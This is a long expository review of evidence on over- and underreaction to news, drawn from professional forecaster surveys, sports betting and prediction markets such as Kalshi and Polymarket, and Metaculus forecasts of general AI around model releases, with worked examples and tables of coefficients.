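In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo and colleagues ran both versions of the regression on 22 forecast series. They combined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members are anonymous, with Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 named financial institutions. The series cover growth, inflation, unemployment, spending and interest rates, mostly up to a year ahead, and the longest run from 1968 to 2016. The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 series, indicating underreaction, while the individual coefficient was negative in 14, indicating overreaction.

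These are some of the results from the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

| Forecast of | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| GDP in current dollars | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Interest rate on the safest corporate bonds | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.22 |
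| Federal government spending | −0.43 (borderline) | −0.59 |

Overreaction by individual forecasters is common but not universal. Bordalo and colleagues found that forecasters underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates, at least when the analysis assumed that shocks to each series simply fade. But many economic series keep moving in one direction for a while and then turn back. When the researchers allowed for this, they found signs of overreaction for these two series too, because forecasters exaggerated both the initial movement and the later return.

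The inflation result also depends on the method. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied forecasts of the same price index in the same survey and found a significantly negative individual coefficient of −0.20 and a consensus coefficient of 1.12. They looked one quarter further ahead and allowed each forecaster to have her own average error. This allowance matters because a forecaster who habitually predicts too high lowers her forecast as news comes in but still ends up too high. Her downward revisions and negative errors look like underreaction, even if she interprets each piece of news correctly.

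Fuhrer reached the opposite conclusion, that individuals significantly underreact to new information, using this survey, its European counterpart and a survey of US consumers. According to Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, Fuhrer argues that the level of the forecast, rather than its revision, predicts the error. A forecast that is too high for any reason has probably been revised up recently, so the revision can appear to predict the error in a regression that leaves out the level.

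Bordalo and colleagues also used the forecasts to estimate θ, which measures the strength of overreaction in the diagnostic expectations model. It averaged 0.59 when they matched the variability of errors and revisions, and 0.42 when they matched the individual coefficients directly. When they required the same value for every series, 0.5 fit best, meaning that forecasters react to news 50% more strongly than they should.

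The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers excluded negative values of θ when they calculated the 0.59 figure. The 0.42 figure depends heavily on federal spending, for which the estimate is 5.46, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 28. The estimates for the other 21 series average only about 0.15. The data are better evidence for the direction of the bias in most series than for any one estimate of its size.

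As the model predicted, overreaction was weaker in more persistent series. Across the 22 series, the correlation between persistence and the individual coefficient was 0.49.

### How both can be true

Individuals can overreact while their average underreacts, as in the earlier case of ten forecasters with different news. A second example gives the size of both coefficients. Everyone starts with a forecast of zero for a quantity x with a variance of 1. Each forecaster then sees a signal equal to x plus her own random noise, which also has a variance of 1. Half of the variation in her signal is noise, so she should forecast 0.5 times her signal. Suppose that she forecasts 0.7 times her signal instead.

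When she sees a signal of 1, x is 0.5 on average. She raises her forecast from 0 to 0.7, which is 0.2 too high, so her error-on-revision coefficient is −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. Across many forecasters, the noise cancels out and the average signal equals x. If x is 1, the consensus forecast is 0.7, which is 0.3 too low, so the consensus coefficient is 0.3/0.7, or +0.43.

| Weight on the signal | Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient |
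|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | +1 |
| 0.7 | −0.29 | +0.43 |

If every forecaster gave her own signal the correct weight, the consensus would underreact even more than it does now. Each forecaster is right to discount her signal because it might be wrong, but averaging the signals removes almost all the noise, so the average should be discounted very little. The consensus can therefore underreact even when no individual is biased, and individual overreaction partly corrects this. The consensus would overreact only if forecasters gave their signals a weight above 1, as they may do for federal spending.

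There is good evidence that real forecasters have different information. Bordalo and colleagues found that for every series, in more than half of quarters, fewer than 80% of forecasters revised in the same direction. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) found in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* that some forecasters' revisions help predict other forecasters' errors, which they would not do if everyone already had the same news.

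When forecasters have more information in common, the consensus should adjust to news faster. This may be why the consensus coefficients for long-term interest rates are close to zero. Bond prices are public and change every day, so everyone who forecasts those rates can see much of what the others know.

### Why pooled probabilities are often made more extreme

People who combine probability forecasts often push the average further from 50%, a practice called extremizing, because averaging can understate the forecasters' combined evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each receives a favourable report that is right four times in five. Both move to 80%, and so does their average. If the reports are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and the pooled forecast should be about 94%. If both forecasters read the same report, 80% is already correct.

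The right adjustment therefore depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone, and on how each reacts to her own evidence. If they overreact and treat a likelihood ratio of 4 as 8, both forecast 89%, and the average needs a much smaller adjustment to reach 94%.

Pushing the average forecast away from 50% can also be the wrong adjustment. If the two forecasters both start at 20% and each correctly moves to 50% after an independent favourable report, the pooled forecast should be 80%, but that adjustment would leave it at 50%. The adjustment should push the average away from the forecasters' starting probability, which is 50% only when they had no initial reason to favour either outcome.

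### Underreaction first, overshooting later

A single coefficient averages over everything that happens after a piece of news, so it can hide a switch between underreaction and overreaction. Angeletos and colleagues followed forecasts for five years after each of two economic shocks, one that accounts for most of the ups and downs of unemployment over the business cycle and one that does the same for inflation. For each quarter after the shock, they compared the outcome with the consensus forecast made three quarters earlier.

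After a shock that raised unemployment, the rate peaked around the third quarter and was back to normal by about the twelfth. Forecasters predicted too little unemployment at first because they were slow to see the rise, then too much because they were slow to see that it was ending. Their errors changed sign after about four quarters for unemployment and about six for inflation.

Angeletos and colleagues explain this by combining noisy information with over-extrapolation, the belief that changes last longer than they do. Suppose 80% of a rise in unemployment remains from one quarter to the next, but forecasters think that 90% does. Suppose also that the consensus recognises only half of the rise in the first quarter, three-quarters in the second, seven-eighths in the third and fifteen-sixteenths in the fourth. Its forecasts of how much of the rise will remain a quarter later are 44%, 16%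 and 2% too low in the first three quarters, and 5% too high in the fourth. The forecasters overestimate persistence throughout, but the consensus forecast becomes too high only once most of them have noticed the shock.

The same combination can explain a puzzle about consensus forecasts. In *Asymmetric Attention*, Kohlhas and Walther (2021) found that forecasters extrapolate too much from recent events even though they underreact to new information. Kohlhas and Walther measured extrapolation by comparing forecast errors with the current level of the variable. If forecasts of growth are too high when growth is high, forecasters are extrapolating. This comparison gives more weight to later quarters after a shock, when forecasters overshoot, than the error-on-revision regression does, which gives more weight to the first few quarters, when forecasters make most of their revisions but have not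 yet fully adjusted.

Kohlhas and Walther suggest a rational explanation, in which people with limited attention concentrate on the parts of the economy that rise and fall with the business cycle. Those parts look good in a boom, so forecasts become too optimistic even though people absorb news in general too slowly. Angeletos and colleagues object that this theory still implies individual coefficients of zero and doesn't match the overshooting they found. But their own evidence for extrapolation in levels is weak. When they repeated the comparison for unemployment and inflation, none of the four estimates differed significantly from zero.

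The evidence for overshooting has a similar weakness, because the published error bands show 68% confidence rather than the usual 95%. But the pattern also appeared after 1984, in a second survey of forecasters, and after other kinds of shock, including changes in technology and oil prices. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2012) found slow adjustment after economic shocks but no overshooting. Angeletos and colleagues point out that the 2012 method forced the errors to keep the same sign, so it could not have revealed a reversal.

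The sequence resembles momentum and long-run reversal in share prices, but in surveys the reversal can't be a reward for risk.

### Reactions to different public news

A forecaster who overreacts on average may still underreact to some kinds of news. Broer and Kohlhas tested this by comparing individual forecasters' inflation errors with information that was public when they answered the survey. Forecasters tended to overestimate inflation when the previous survey's consensus was higher, so they had given that consensus too much weight. They also overreacted to recent inflation but underreacted to changes in the exchange rate and unemployment.

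Diagnostic expectations imply overreaction to all the news that a forecaster notices, so they have trouble explaining underreaction to some public signals. Broer and Kohlhas propose that each forecaster believes her information is better than it really is, and also better than other people's. Because she thinks others know little, she expects the consensus to move only slightly when something important happens. If it moves by half a point, she concludes that something very important must have happened, and overreacts. But for the same reason, she may dismiss a public signal that reflects other people's choices, and so underreact. Either effect can be stronger, depending on the signal.

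The overreaction to the previous consensus is more informative than the underreaction to other signals, because inattention can produce underreaction in this test but not overreaction. Forecasters who hadn't looked at the latest exchange rate would appear to underreact to it, even if they correctly interpreted the news they did read.

### Noise in individual answers

Random error in the answers also pushes the individual coefficient below zero, and a moderate amount would be enough to look like overreaction. If rational forecasters added a random amount to every forecast, with a standard deviation a little under 60% of that of their genuine revisions, their coefficient would be −0.2, the figure Broer and Kohlhas found for inflation. The random amounts would mostly cancel in the average of 40 answers, so the consensus coefficient would hardly change. Rational forecasters whose answers contain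 random error would therefore also produce a negative individual coefficient alongside a positive consensus one.

Bordalo and colleagues responded by regressing errors in forecasts for two quarters ahead on revisions to forecasts for three quarters ahead, so that a typing mistake in one number couldn't affect the other. The relationship was still strongly negative. This test deals with slips and rounding, but not with a passing mood that makes a forecaster raise all her forecasts at once.

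Overreaction to the previous consensus is harder to attribute to noise, because that consensus was published before the forecasters answered and should be unrelated to random mistakes in their answers. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the apparent overreaction, at least for inflation.

### Strategic motives

Forecasters may also hold back or exaggerate revisions to influence how clients see them. If a forecaster who wants to seem consistent minimises her squared error plus α times the square of her revision, her error equals α times her revision on average. The regression then gives a coefficient of α, just as if she had received the news slowly. She might also stay close to the consensus to avoid being wrong alone, which also looks like underreaction. But if only the most accurate forecaster gets attention, each forecaster has a reason to exaggerate how her view differs from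 the others, which looks like overreaction.

Comparing anonymous forecasts with named ones partly tests whether forecasters distort their answers to gain publicity. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous and Blue Chip names its forecasters, yet Bordalo and colleagues found similar results in both. They also found overreaction in forecasts for the current quarter, where a forecaster who smooths her revisions should underreact. The comparison between surveys isn't conclusive, because anonymous forecasters may submit the numbers they have already given to clients.

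If forecasters disliked errors in one direction more than the other, they would bias their forecasts, and their average error would not be zero. Average errors were close to zero for most series, except interest rates. Forecasts of interest rates were too high during a long decline, but a slow response to the trend explains this better than a particular dislike of underestimating rates.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar rigidity in the inflation expectations of consumers, who have no clients, and in those implied by financial markets. This is the best evidence against strategic motives as the explanation for the consensus result.

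### Coefficients that change over time

Angeletos and colleagues estimated the regressions for 1968 to 2017 and again without the years before 1984, which included the oil crises and the fight against high inflation.

| Forecast | 1968–2017 | 1984–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, consensus | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Unemployment, individual | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Inflation, consensus | 1.53 | 0.29 (not significant) |
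| Inflation, individual | 0.14 (not significant) | −0.26 |

The unemployment results hardly change, but the inflation results do. The best-known example of consensus underreaction comes largely from before 1984, while individual overreaction to inflation news is clear only afterwards. The decline in the consensus coefficient is hard to reconcile with Coibion and Gorodnichenko's estimate that information rigidity was lowest around 1983–84 and then rose. They had expected a rise because forecasters have less reason to pay attention when the economy is calm.

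In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) ran separate regressions for 24 forecasters who had each answered the survey many times between 1969 and 2014. They found that the coefficients shifted at particular dates. They also showed that if inflation switches between regimes, even fully informed rational forecasters can produce a positive or a negative coefficient. In that case, the sign alone can't reveal a bias. Farmer and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their simulations of slow learning.

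A rational model with regular switches between regimes predicts one stable coefficient over the long run, as do the behavioural models that Frydman and Stillwagon tested, so shifts in the coefficient count against all of them. Frydman and Stillwagon conclude that forecasters revise their methods when the economy changes in ways nobody could have foreseen. If so, a coefficient from one period is a poor guide to how far to correct a forecast in another.

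Even when the bias is stable, correcting it may not improve a forecast much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a study by Crowe, who found that adjusting consensus forecasts for their latest revision would have reduced the mean squared error between 2007 and 2009 by about 5%, and so the typical error by about 2.5%.

Clements studied the 50 people who answered the Survey of Professional Forecasters most often between 1990 and 2017. He adjusted each person's forecasts of output, consumption and investment using only that person's record up to the time of the forecast. Before the adjustment, some forecasters were consistently more accurate than others. Afterwards, the evidence for lasting differences was much weaker, so the less accurate forecasters had probably made poorer use of the information they had.

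## Betting and prediction markets

Betting and prediction markets record prices every minute or even every second, so they can show what happens in the minutes after a piece of news. Surveys of economists come out every few months, which is too rarely to show this. Most studies find that prices in these markets respond to news almost at once and in the right direction, but the studies disagree about whether the first response is large enough.

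### Why contracts on events are easier to test

A typical contract pays $1 if a team wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance of winning. The result settles the contract's value within hours, so these markets largely avoid the joint-hypothesis problem. The news, such as a goal, is also cleaner than company news because nobody can leak it beforehand or delay its release. Insiders may trade on a company's earnings before they are published, and managers choose when to publish them.

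A correct price keeps moving during a match even when nobody scores. Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, give the example of a football match in which one team would normally score 1.0 goals and the other 0.7. If the stronger team leads 1–0 after 30 minutes, it has a 78% chance of winning. If neither team scores in the next half hour, that chance rises to 84%. A researcher who saw the price climb like this might conclude that bettors had underreacted to the goal. According to Choi and Hui, Gil and Levitt drew that conclusion from 50 matches at the 2002 World Cup, in which prices drifted for ten to fifteen minutes after goals. Croxson and Reade objected that efficient prices would have drifted too.

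### Goals just before half-time

Reade and Croxson (2013), in *Information and Efficiency*, studied betting prices after goals scored just before half-time. Betting continues during the break, but nobody can score, so a price that already fully reflects the goal should not change. They found no drift and concluded that prices update "swiftly and fully".

The result is better evidence that prices stop moving soon after news than that they stop at the right level. The price would still have stayed flat during the break if bettors had pushed it too far and saw no reason to change their minds before play resumed. The sample was also small, with 53 matches. To test whether prices settle at the right level, researchers have to compare them with the results of many matches.

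### Expected and surprising goals

Choi and Hui made that comparison for the first goal in 2,017 matches on the Betfair exchange between 2006 and 2011. They measured surprise as the other team's chance of winning minus the scoring team's chance, one minute before the goal. Two minutes after the goal, the best fit was

correct log-odds = log-odds in the price + 0.157 − 0.385 × surprise.

Suppose a favourite with a 65% chance of winning scores against a team with a 15% chance, so that surprise is −0.5. If the price then implies 80%, the formula gives a correct probability of 85%, so bettors have underreacted. If an outsider with a 10% chance scores against a team with a 70% chance, surprise is 0.6. If the price then implies 40%, the formula gives 38%, so bettors have slightly overreacted. Underreaction changes to overreaction at a surprise of about 0.4, or closer to 0.6 in a second model that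 follows the match second by second.

The evidence is stronger for the underreaction to expected goals than for the overreaction to surprising ones, which Choi and Hui could not distinguish from chance when they simply counted wins. Both errors shrank by about 40% a minute and had almost gone after five minutes. A strategy of betting on the scoring team after most goals, and against it after very surprising ones, earned 2.79% after commission if the bettor acted two minutes after the goal. But Choi and Hui tested the strategy on the same matches in which they had found the pattern, so it would probably earn less on other matches.

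### Shots that hit the post

A price can also be wrong before any news arrives. Bettors often pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, an error called the favourite–longshot bias. When a favourite scores, the price of its contract becomes high, but the bias keeps it lower than it should be, as if bettors had underreacted. When an outsider scores, the price of its contract may still be fairly low, but the bias makes it higher than it should be, as if they had overreacted. Choi and Hui found this pattern. They checked that prices were accurate before kick-off, but the bias can grow during a match.

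In *How Market Prices React to Information*, Gauriot and Page (2020) separated the two errors using 5,176 shots that hit a goalpost in the five largest European leagues between 2006 and 2014. Of these, 970 went in and 4,206 bounced out. Whether such a shot goes in is close to random, so the misses show how accurate prices would have been without a goal. Gauriot and Page matched each shot with others taken an average of 54 centimetres away, and compared what buyers of the shooting team's contract earned after goals and after misses.

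Buyers earned an average of 1.1 cents more per $1 contract after a goal than after a miss, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 3.1 cents, so any average misreaction was small. Gauriot and Page found signs of significant underreaction in several situations when they analysed the same data without comparing goals with misses, but most of these disappeared once they allowed for the bias already in prices.

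The main exception was a goal that broke a tie in the last 15 minutes. Prices then moved about 17 percentage points too little, and some of the error remained five minutes later. Gauriot and Page ran 132 tests on different situations, but this result held after a correction for the number of tests. The size of the error is uncertain because the estimate is based on only 296 shots. In the published version, Gauriot and Page (2026) describe the underreaction to large shocks as short-lived.

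This exception resembles the underreaction to strong signals that Augenblick and colleagues found in card experiments, but the cause may be that bettors run out of money. Someone with £100 can buy 500 contracts at 20p each but only 111 at 90p. A late deciding goal pushes the price so high that each pound buys few contracts, and people who have bet all afternoon may have little money left. Betting volume fits this explanation, as a goal of this kind led to about £86,000 of extra trading, compared with £17,000 for the average goal.

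Gauriot and Page suggest that prices usually react well to goals because everyone watching notices a goal and knows which team it helps. Many kinds of company news are less visible and harder to interpret.

### Basketball games on Kalshi

Basketball produces news almost continuously, unlike football, where goals are rare. Angelini and De Angelis (2026) used this to study how much prices move in a single minute in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* They matched prices on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for contracts on events, with play-by-play records of 1,438 National Basketball Association (NBA) games from April 2025 to May 2026. For each minute of each game, they took the midpoint between the highest price a buyer was offering and the lowest a seller would accept.

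Prices were accurate before the games began. In the 24 hours before a game, a one-point rise in the price went with a rise of about 1.29 points in the team's chance of winning. That is an error-on-revision coefficient of 0.29, which would indicate underreaction, but the standard error is 0.22, so the result could easily be chance.

During games, prices moved in the right direction, rising by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the team had outscored its opponent over the previous minute, 3.7 points after a three-point shot and 4.5 points when the team took the lead. To judge whether these moves were large enough, Angelini and De Angelis built a benchmark model that estimates each team's chance of winning from the price before the game, the score, the time left, home advantage and recent scoring. They split the games into five groups and estimated the chances in each group with a model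 fitted to the other four, so no game influenced its own benchmark.

When the benchmark rose by 10 percentage points in a minute, the price rose by only 6.4 points in that minute. The size of this gap also predicted the changes that followed. The table shows the average changes after a minute in which the benchmark rose by 10 points more than the price. The last column is derived from the other two and is approximate because the samples differ slightly.

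| Time after the gap appeared | Further change in price | Price change minus benchmark change | Implied change in benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | +1.5 points | +3.8 points | −2.3 points |
| 5 minutes | +2.0 points | +4.6 points | −2.6 points |
| 15 minutes | +2.4 points | +4.8 points | −2.5 points |

Angelini and De Angelis conclude that prices absorb public news gradually. But at least half of the gap between the price and the benchmark closed because the benchmark fell back, and the rest because the price caught up. A correct probability would not fall back predictably, so traders were partly right not to follow the benchmark all the way.

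### How far the result depends on the benchmark

The benchmark may exaggerate the importance of a basket because the variables that Angelini and De Angelis list do not include which team has the ball. NBA teams score a little over one point per possession on average. When a team with the ball scores two, it has done only about one point better than expected, but a model that uses only the score counts the basket as two points of news. Minute-by-minute changes in the benchmark would then be too large, and prices that moved correctly would seem to move too little.

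Random error in the benchmark has the same effect. If about a third of the variation in its changes were noise, a market that reacted perfectly would produce a slope of about 0.64. The benchmark was also no more accurate than the live market price. Both had a Brier score of 0.164, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Equal scores don't rule out slow reactions, because traders can see injuries and tired players that the benchmark ignores, but they give little reason to treat every difference as the market's error.

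Angelini and De Angelis tried four other versions of the benchmark, and the slope stayed between 0.637 and 0.698. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact formula, but missing information could still affect it, because all the versions used the same kinds of data. Restricting the sample to minutes with active trading and narrow spreads raised the slope only to about 0.66.

The further change in the price is better evidence of underreaction, because public information should not predict it, even if the benchmark is poor. After a 10-point rise in the benchmark, the price rises 6.4 points in the first minute and, by the table's figures, about 0.9 points more over the next 15 minutes. On this rough calculation, nearly nine-tenths of the price's eventual move happens in the first minute. Some of the rest may be recovery from temporary errors in quoted prices. Prices on Kalshi therefore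 probably underreact within the minute, but by much less than 0.64 suggests.

Traders could not easily have profited from the drift. Across all gaps, a trader who bought or sold at the midpoint would have gained about 0.4 cents per contract. At the available prices, she would have lost 1.2 cents, because she has to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one. This helps explain why the drift survives. The last few tenths of a point are still informative to someone who only wants to know a team's chances, because she doesn't pay the spread.

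### Vivid events and thin trading

Angelini and De Angelis also tested whether attention and trading conditions affect the gap. They rated minutes by how thin trading was and how vivid the action was, with high vividness scores for three-point shots, lead changes and long scoring runs. Under average trading conditions, gaps were smaller when the action was vivid, as in the stock studies where investors reacted faster to prominent news. This difference shrank as trading thinned and, by their estimates, disappeared when trading was about 1.9 standard deviations thinner than average. In still thinner markets, gaps were larger when the action was vivid.

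This suggests that traders notice a dramatic play but can't always find someone to trade with at a reasonable price. But the effects are small. With average trading, an increase of one standard deviation in vividness reduced the gap by about a quarter of a percentage point. Thin trading did not speed up the later correction, and after 15 minutes had slowed it slightly.

### What the movement test adds

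Gradual adjustment reduces the movement a researcher measures over short intervals. If a price jumps by 10 points in one minute, its squared movement is 0.01. If it moves 6.4 points in one minute and another 3.6 in the next, the total is 0.0054. A researcher who checked the price every ten minutes would record 0.01 in both cases. The choice of interval therefore affects the movement test when prices adjust slowly, but on average it has no effect when prices are rational.

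Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, point out that people who update correctly rarely become very confident when their beliefs have moved little. Augenblick and colleagues found that beliefs moved too little late in basketball games on Betfair. The Kalshi data are consistent with this, since the slope on the benchmark fell to about 0.51 near the end of close games.

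The two studies differ about the early part of games, when Betfair prices moved too much but Kalshi prices seemed to react too little, as they did throughout. The Kalshi regression measures only how far prices follow the benchmark, while the movement test counts every change, including those unrelated to the game. A price could therefore respond too little to each basket and still move too much between baskets, which would produce both results. The studies cover different exchanges and years, so comparing them can't show whether this happened.

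### Momentum before a game

Betting markets can help show whether momentum comes from underreaction or delayed overreaction, because the outcome of a game determines a contract's value regardless of what bettors believe.

*Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* (Moskowitz, 2021) found strong evidence of momentum in betting on professional sports and attributed it to delayed overreaction. An earlier draft covers more than 100,000 contracts in basketball, American football, baseball and ice hockey over almost three decades. Momentum moved prices between the opening and the close of betting, and the outcomes of the games then completely reversed the move. Suppose a bet that pays $1 if a team wins opens at 50 cents, and bettors push it to 53. If they were reacting late to real news, such teams would win 53% of the time. The complete reversal implies that they would win only about 50% of the time,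 so people who bought at 53 cents would lose three cents on average.

This is cleaner evidence of overreaction than stock returns can provide. But the profits from betting against the pattern were too small to cover trading costs and were a fraction of those in financial markets. The kind of mistake bettors make may therefore explain only part of the momentum in share prices.

The finding is consistent with Kalshi's closing prices being accurate. Moskowitz isolates one reason that prices move before a game, while the Kalshi estimate covers all of them, including injuries and line-up changes that affect a team's chances.

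### Political prices too close to 50%

Prices can also stay too close to 50% for weeks. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes using 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and time to resolution, Le estimated how much the log-odds in the price should be multiplied by to match outcomes. A value above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a value below 1 means they were too extreme.

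For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before resolution, the multiplier was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. The table gives the same calculation for other subjects and periods. These calculations use only the multipliers and don't account for any general tendency for prices to be too high or too low.

| Subject | 70 cents, 12–24 hours before | 70 cents, 2–7 days before | 70 cents, over a month before |
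|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 71% | 69% |

Underreaction could cause this pattern, because prices will stay too close to the middle if traders begin near 50% and move only part of the way on each piece of news. But the favourite–longshot bias produces the same pattern even if traders react correctly to every new fact. Le's data show that price levels were wrong, which is weaker evidence about reactions to news than a study of price changes would be.

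The political figures also depend on relatively few events, despite the number of trades. Many contracts concern the same few elections, and the Kalshi data run only from July 2021 to the end of 2025. If favourites happened to win more of the important contests in those years than could reasonably have been expected, prices would look too cautious. Polymarket shows the same political pattern, with an average multiplier of 1.45, but this evidence is not fully independent because traders on both exchanges bet on many of the same events. Le estimates that about half of the variation in the multipliers is estimation noise.

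Reading a price of 70 cents in a political market as a probability somewhat above 70% is therefore reasonable, but replacing it with 83% is risky. On Kalshi, the prices of large political trades were further from the correct probabilities than those of small ones, though this difference was not robust on Polymarket, so the size of a trade is not a reliable guide to its accuracy.

### How much money moves a price

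Large price moves can happen without important news. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, searched two years of trades for moves of at least five percentage points that came with unusually heavy buying or selling in one direction. They found 44,976 such moves, excluding the last 48 hours before each contract resolved.

They also estimated how much net buying or selling usually accompanies a five-point move. The median was $21,773 overall, ranging from $110,183 in sports to $6,800 in culture, with technology at $8,144. They could estimate it for only 43% of the contracts, and the figures describe ordinary trading, not what it would cost someone to move a price on purpose. Still, in a typical technology market, a single trader with a few thousand dollars could plausibly account for a move that looks like a change in collective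 opinion.

In Ibrahim and Zaki's account, heavy buying may come from someone who has read the news first, which gives other traders good reason to follow. They don't treat the resulting price moves as manipulation or mistakes. If the buyer knew nothing, the price should return once others realise this, which may take time. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi in which deliberate trades moved prices, and the prices did not quickly return.

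Journalists also quoted a market's odds about a third more often after one of these moves than in the same market's ordinary weeks. People who follow markets through the press are therefore more likely to see a price that has just jumped than a stable one, whether or not the jump lasts.

### When a contract takes years to resolve

Most of the clean tests use contracts that end within hours. Choi and Hui expected errors to last longer in markets that stay open longer, trade less or use play money. But nothing suggests that errors last for a fixed share of a contract's life, since traders can read a news story as quickly in a two-year market as in a short one. An error that lasts five minutes, about 5% of a football match, therefore doesn't imply one of more than five weeks in a two-year contract. The in-play studies give no figure for how long correction should take in longer markets.

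Traders have less reason to correct the price of a contract that resolves far in the future. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within two years, but the market says 5%. Someone who bets against it pays 95 cents for a contract worth 99 cents on average. Her expected gain is about 2% a year, so if the exchange pays no interest, she may do better with a savings account. She could sell earlier, but she would profit only if other traders had corrected the price by then. This may be one reason that prices more than a month from resolution are often too close to 50%.

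Researchers also lack a benchmark for judging prices on new kinds of events. Thousands of basketball games show how often a team that leads by six points with ten minutes left goes on to win, but no similar record exists for a new treaty or technology. News about these events is harder to interpret, and a single outcome after two years gives researchers little evidence of whether the price moved correctly along the way.

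Correct prices can also move a lot because time passes. For example, an event might have a 50% chance of happening within two years, with the same chance each month if it hasn't happened yet. If the first year passes without it, the chance that it happens by the deadline should fall to 29%. The price should therefore drift down by 21 points over that year, even if traders react perfectly to all the news.

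## AI forecasts and asset prices around model releases

The best-known crowd forecast of advanced AI opened in August 2020 and may not resolve for years, so nobody can yet compare it with an outcome. Researchers have studied how it moves when companies release new models, and whether bonds and shares move at the same time. They have found some common movement but haven't tested whether the first reactions were too large or too small.

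### The Metaculus question on general AI

In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), users predict when a single AI system will first be able to pass an adversarial Turing test, use robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions, and show a high level of knowledge in many fields. In the Turing test, people try to expose the system as a machine. According to a copy of the question under the same title on the play-money market Manifold, the test lasts two hours and participants can send images and audio files as well as text.

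If forecasters expect the robotics criterion to be met last, even a new chatbot that is much better at writing or coding should move their dates only a little.

The median is the date by which the community gives the system a 50% chance of arriving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was about 50 years away in 2020. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how it moved later during 2025, and Longterm Wiki kept a copy of the question page from March 2026. The other figures in the table come from Metaculus, where the number of forecasters grew from 1,437 around December 2024 to about 1,900 in late 2026.

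| When | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | 8 |
| Around December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| Around February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| Around January 2026 | November 2033 | 8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| November 2026 | April 2030 | 3.5 |

The median forecast shifted later by three and a half years during 2025, then returned in 2026 to within two weeks of its February 2025 date. This looks like an overreaction that later reversed, but it is only one series, and forecasters received a lot of news over that period.

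A modest change in probability can also move the median date a lot. Around December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of arrival before late July 2027 and another 25% between then and January 2032. If they spread the second 25% evenly, each percentage point covered about two months, so moving the median 21 months earlier, to April 2030, required a shift of only about ten points.

### Thirty model releases

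In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how this forecast and US bond yields moved around new model releases. Their July 2026 version covers major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these companies because their models most consistently appeared near the top of a public leaderboard. Two models came out on the same day in March 2023, which left 30 separate dates.

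For each date, Andrews and Farboodi compared the Metaculus median 15 trading days before the release with the median 15 trading days after it. A move to an earlier date suggests that forecasters saw faster progress than they had expected, and a move to a later date suggests that they were disappointed.

| Period | Median moved earlier | Median moved later |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to December 2023 | 5 | 2 |
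| 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least as uneven as 17 to 13 about 58% of the time, so someone who knew only that a company was about to release a model had no good reason to expect the median to move earlier. Forecasters already expect new models to be better than old ones. The median should move earlier only if a model is better or arrives sooner than expected.

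The count can't rule out a mild tendency in either direction. Rejecting even odds at the usual 5% level would take a split of at least 21 to 9. If the median really moved earlier after 60% of releases, 30 independent releases would produce a split that uneven only about 18% of the time. These releases also aren't independent, because their windows overlap. For example, Google and OpenAI released models on January 30 and 31, 2025, so the two windows contain almost the same news.

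In 2025, the median moved earlier around nine of the 16 release dates but ended the year more than two years later than it started. A count of directions is a poor measure of the overall movement because it ignores the size of each move. Six of the releases also came between January 30 and March 25, so one move to an earlier date could have contributed to several of the nine.

### Bond yields around the same releases

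A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. Andrews and Farboodi studied government bonds because the payments on these bonds don't depend on the profits of AI companies. If bond prices still move in response to AI news, investors may expect AI to affect the whole economy.

To measure the reaction, Andrews and Farboodi regressed each day's change in yields on how many trading days before or after a release it fell. Adding up the daily estimates gives the total change over a window, and the regression allows one day to belong to the windows of several releases. They then checked whether the changes were larger than chance would produce. In one test, they 5,000 times replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years. In another, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield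 data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test requires weaker assumptions about when companies release models, but it could only use releases up to early July 2025.

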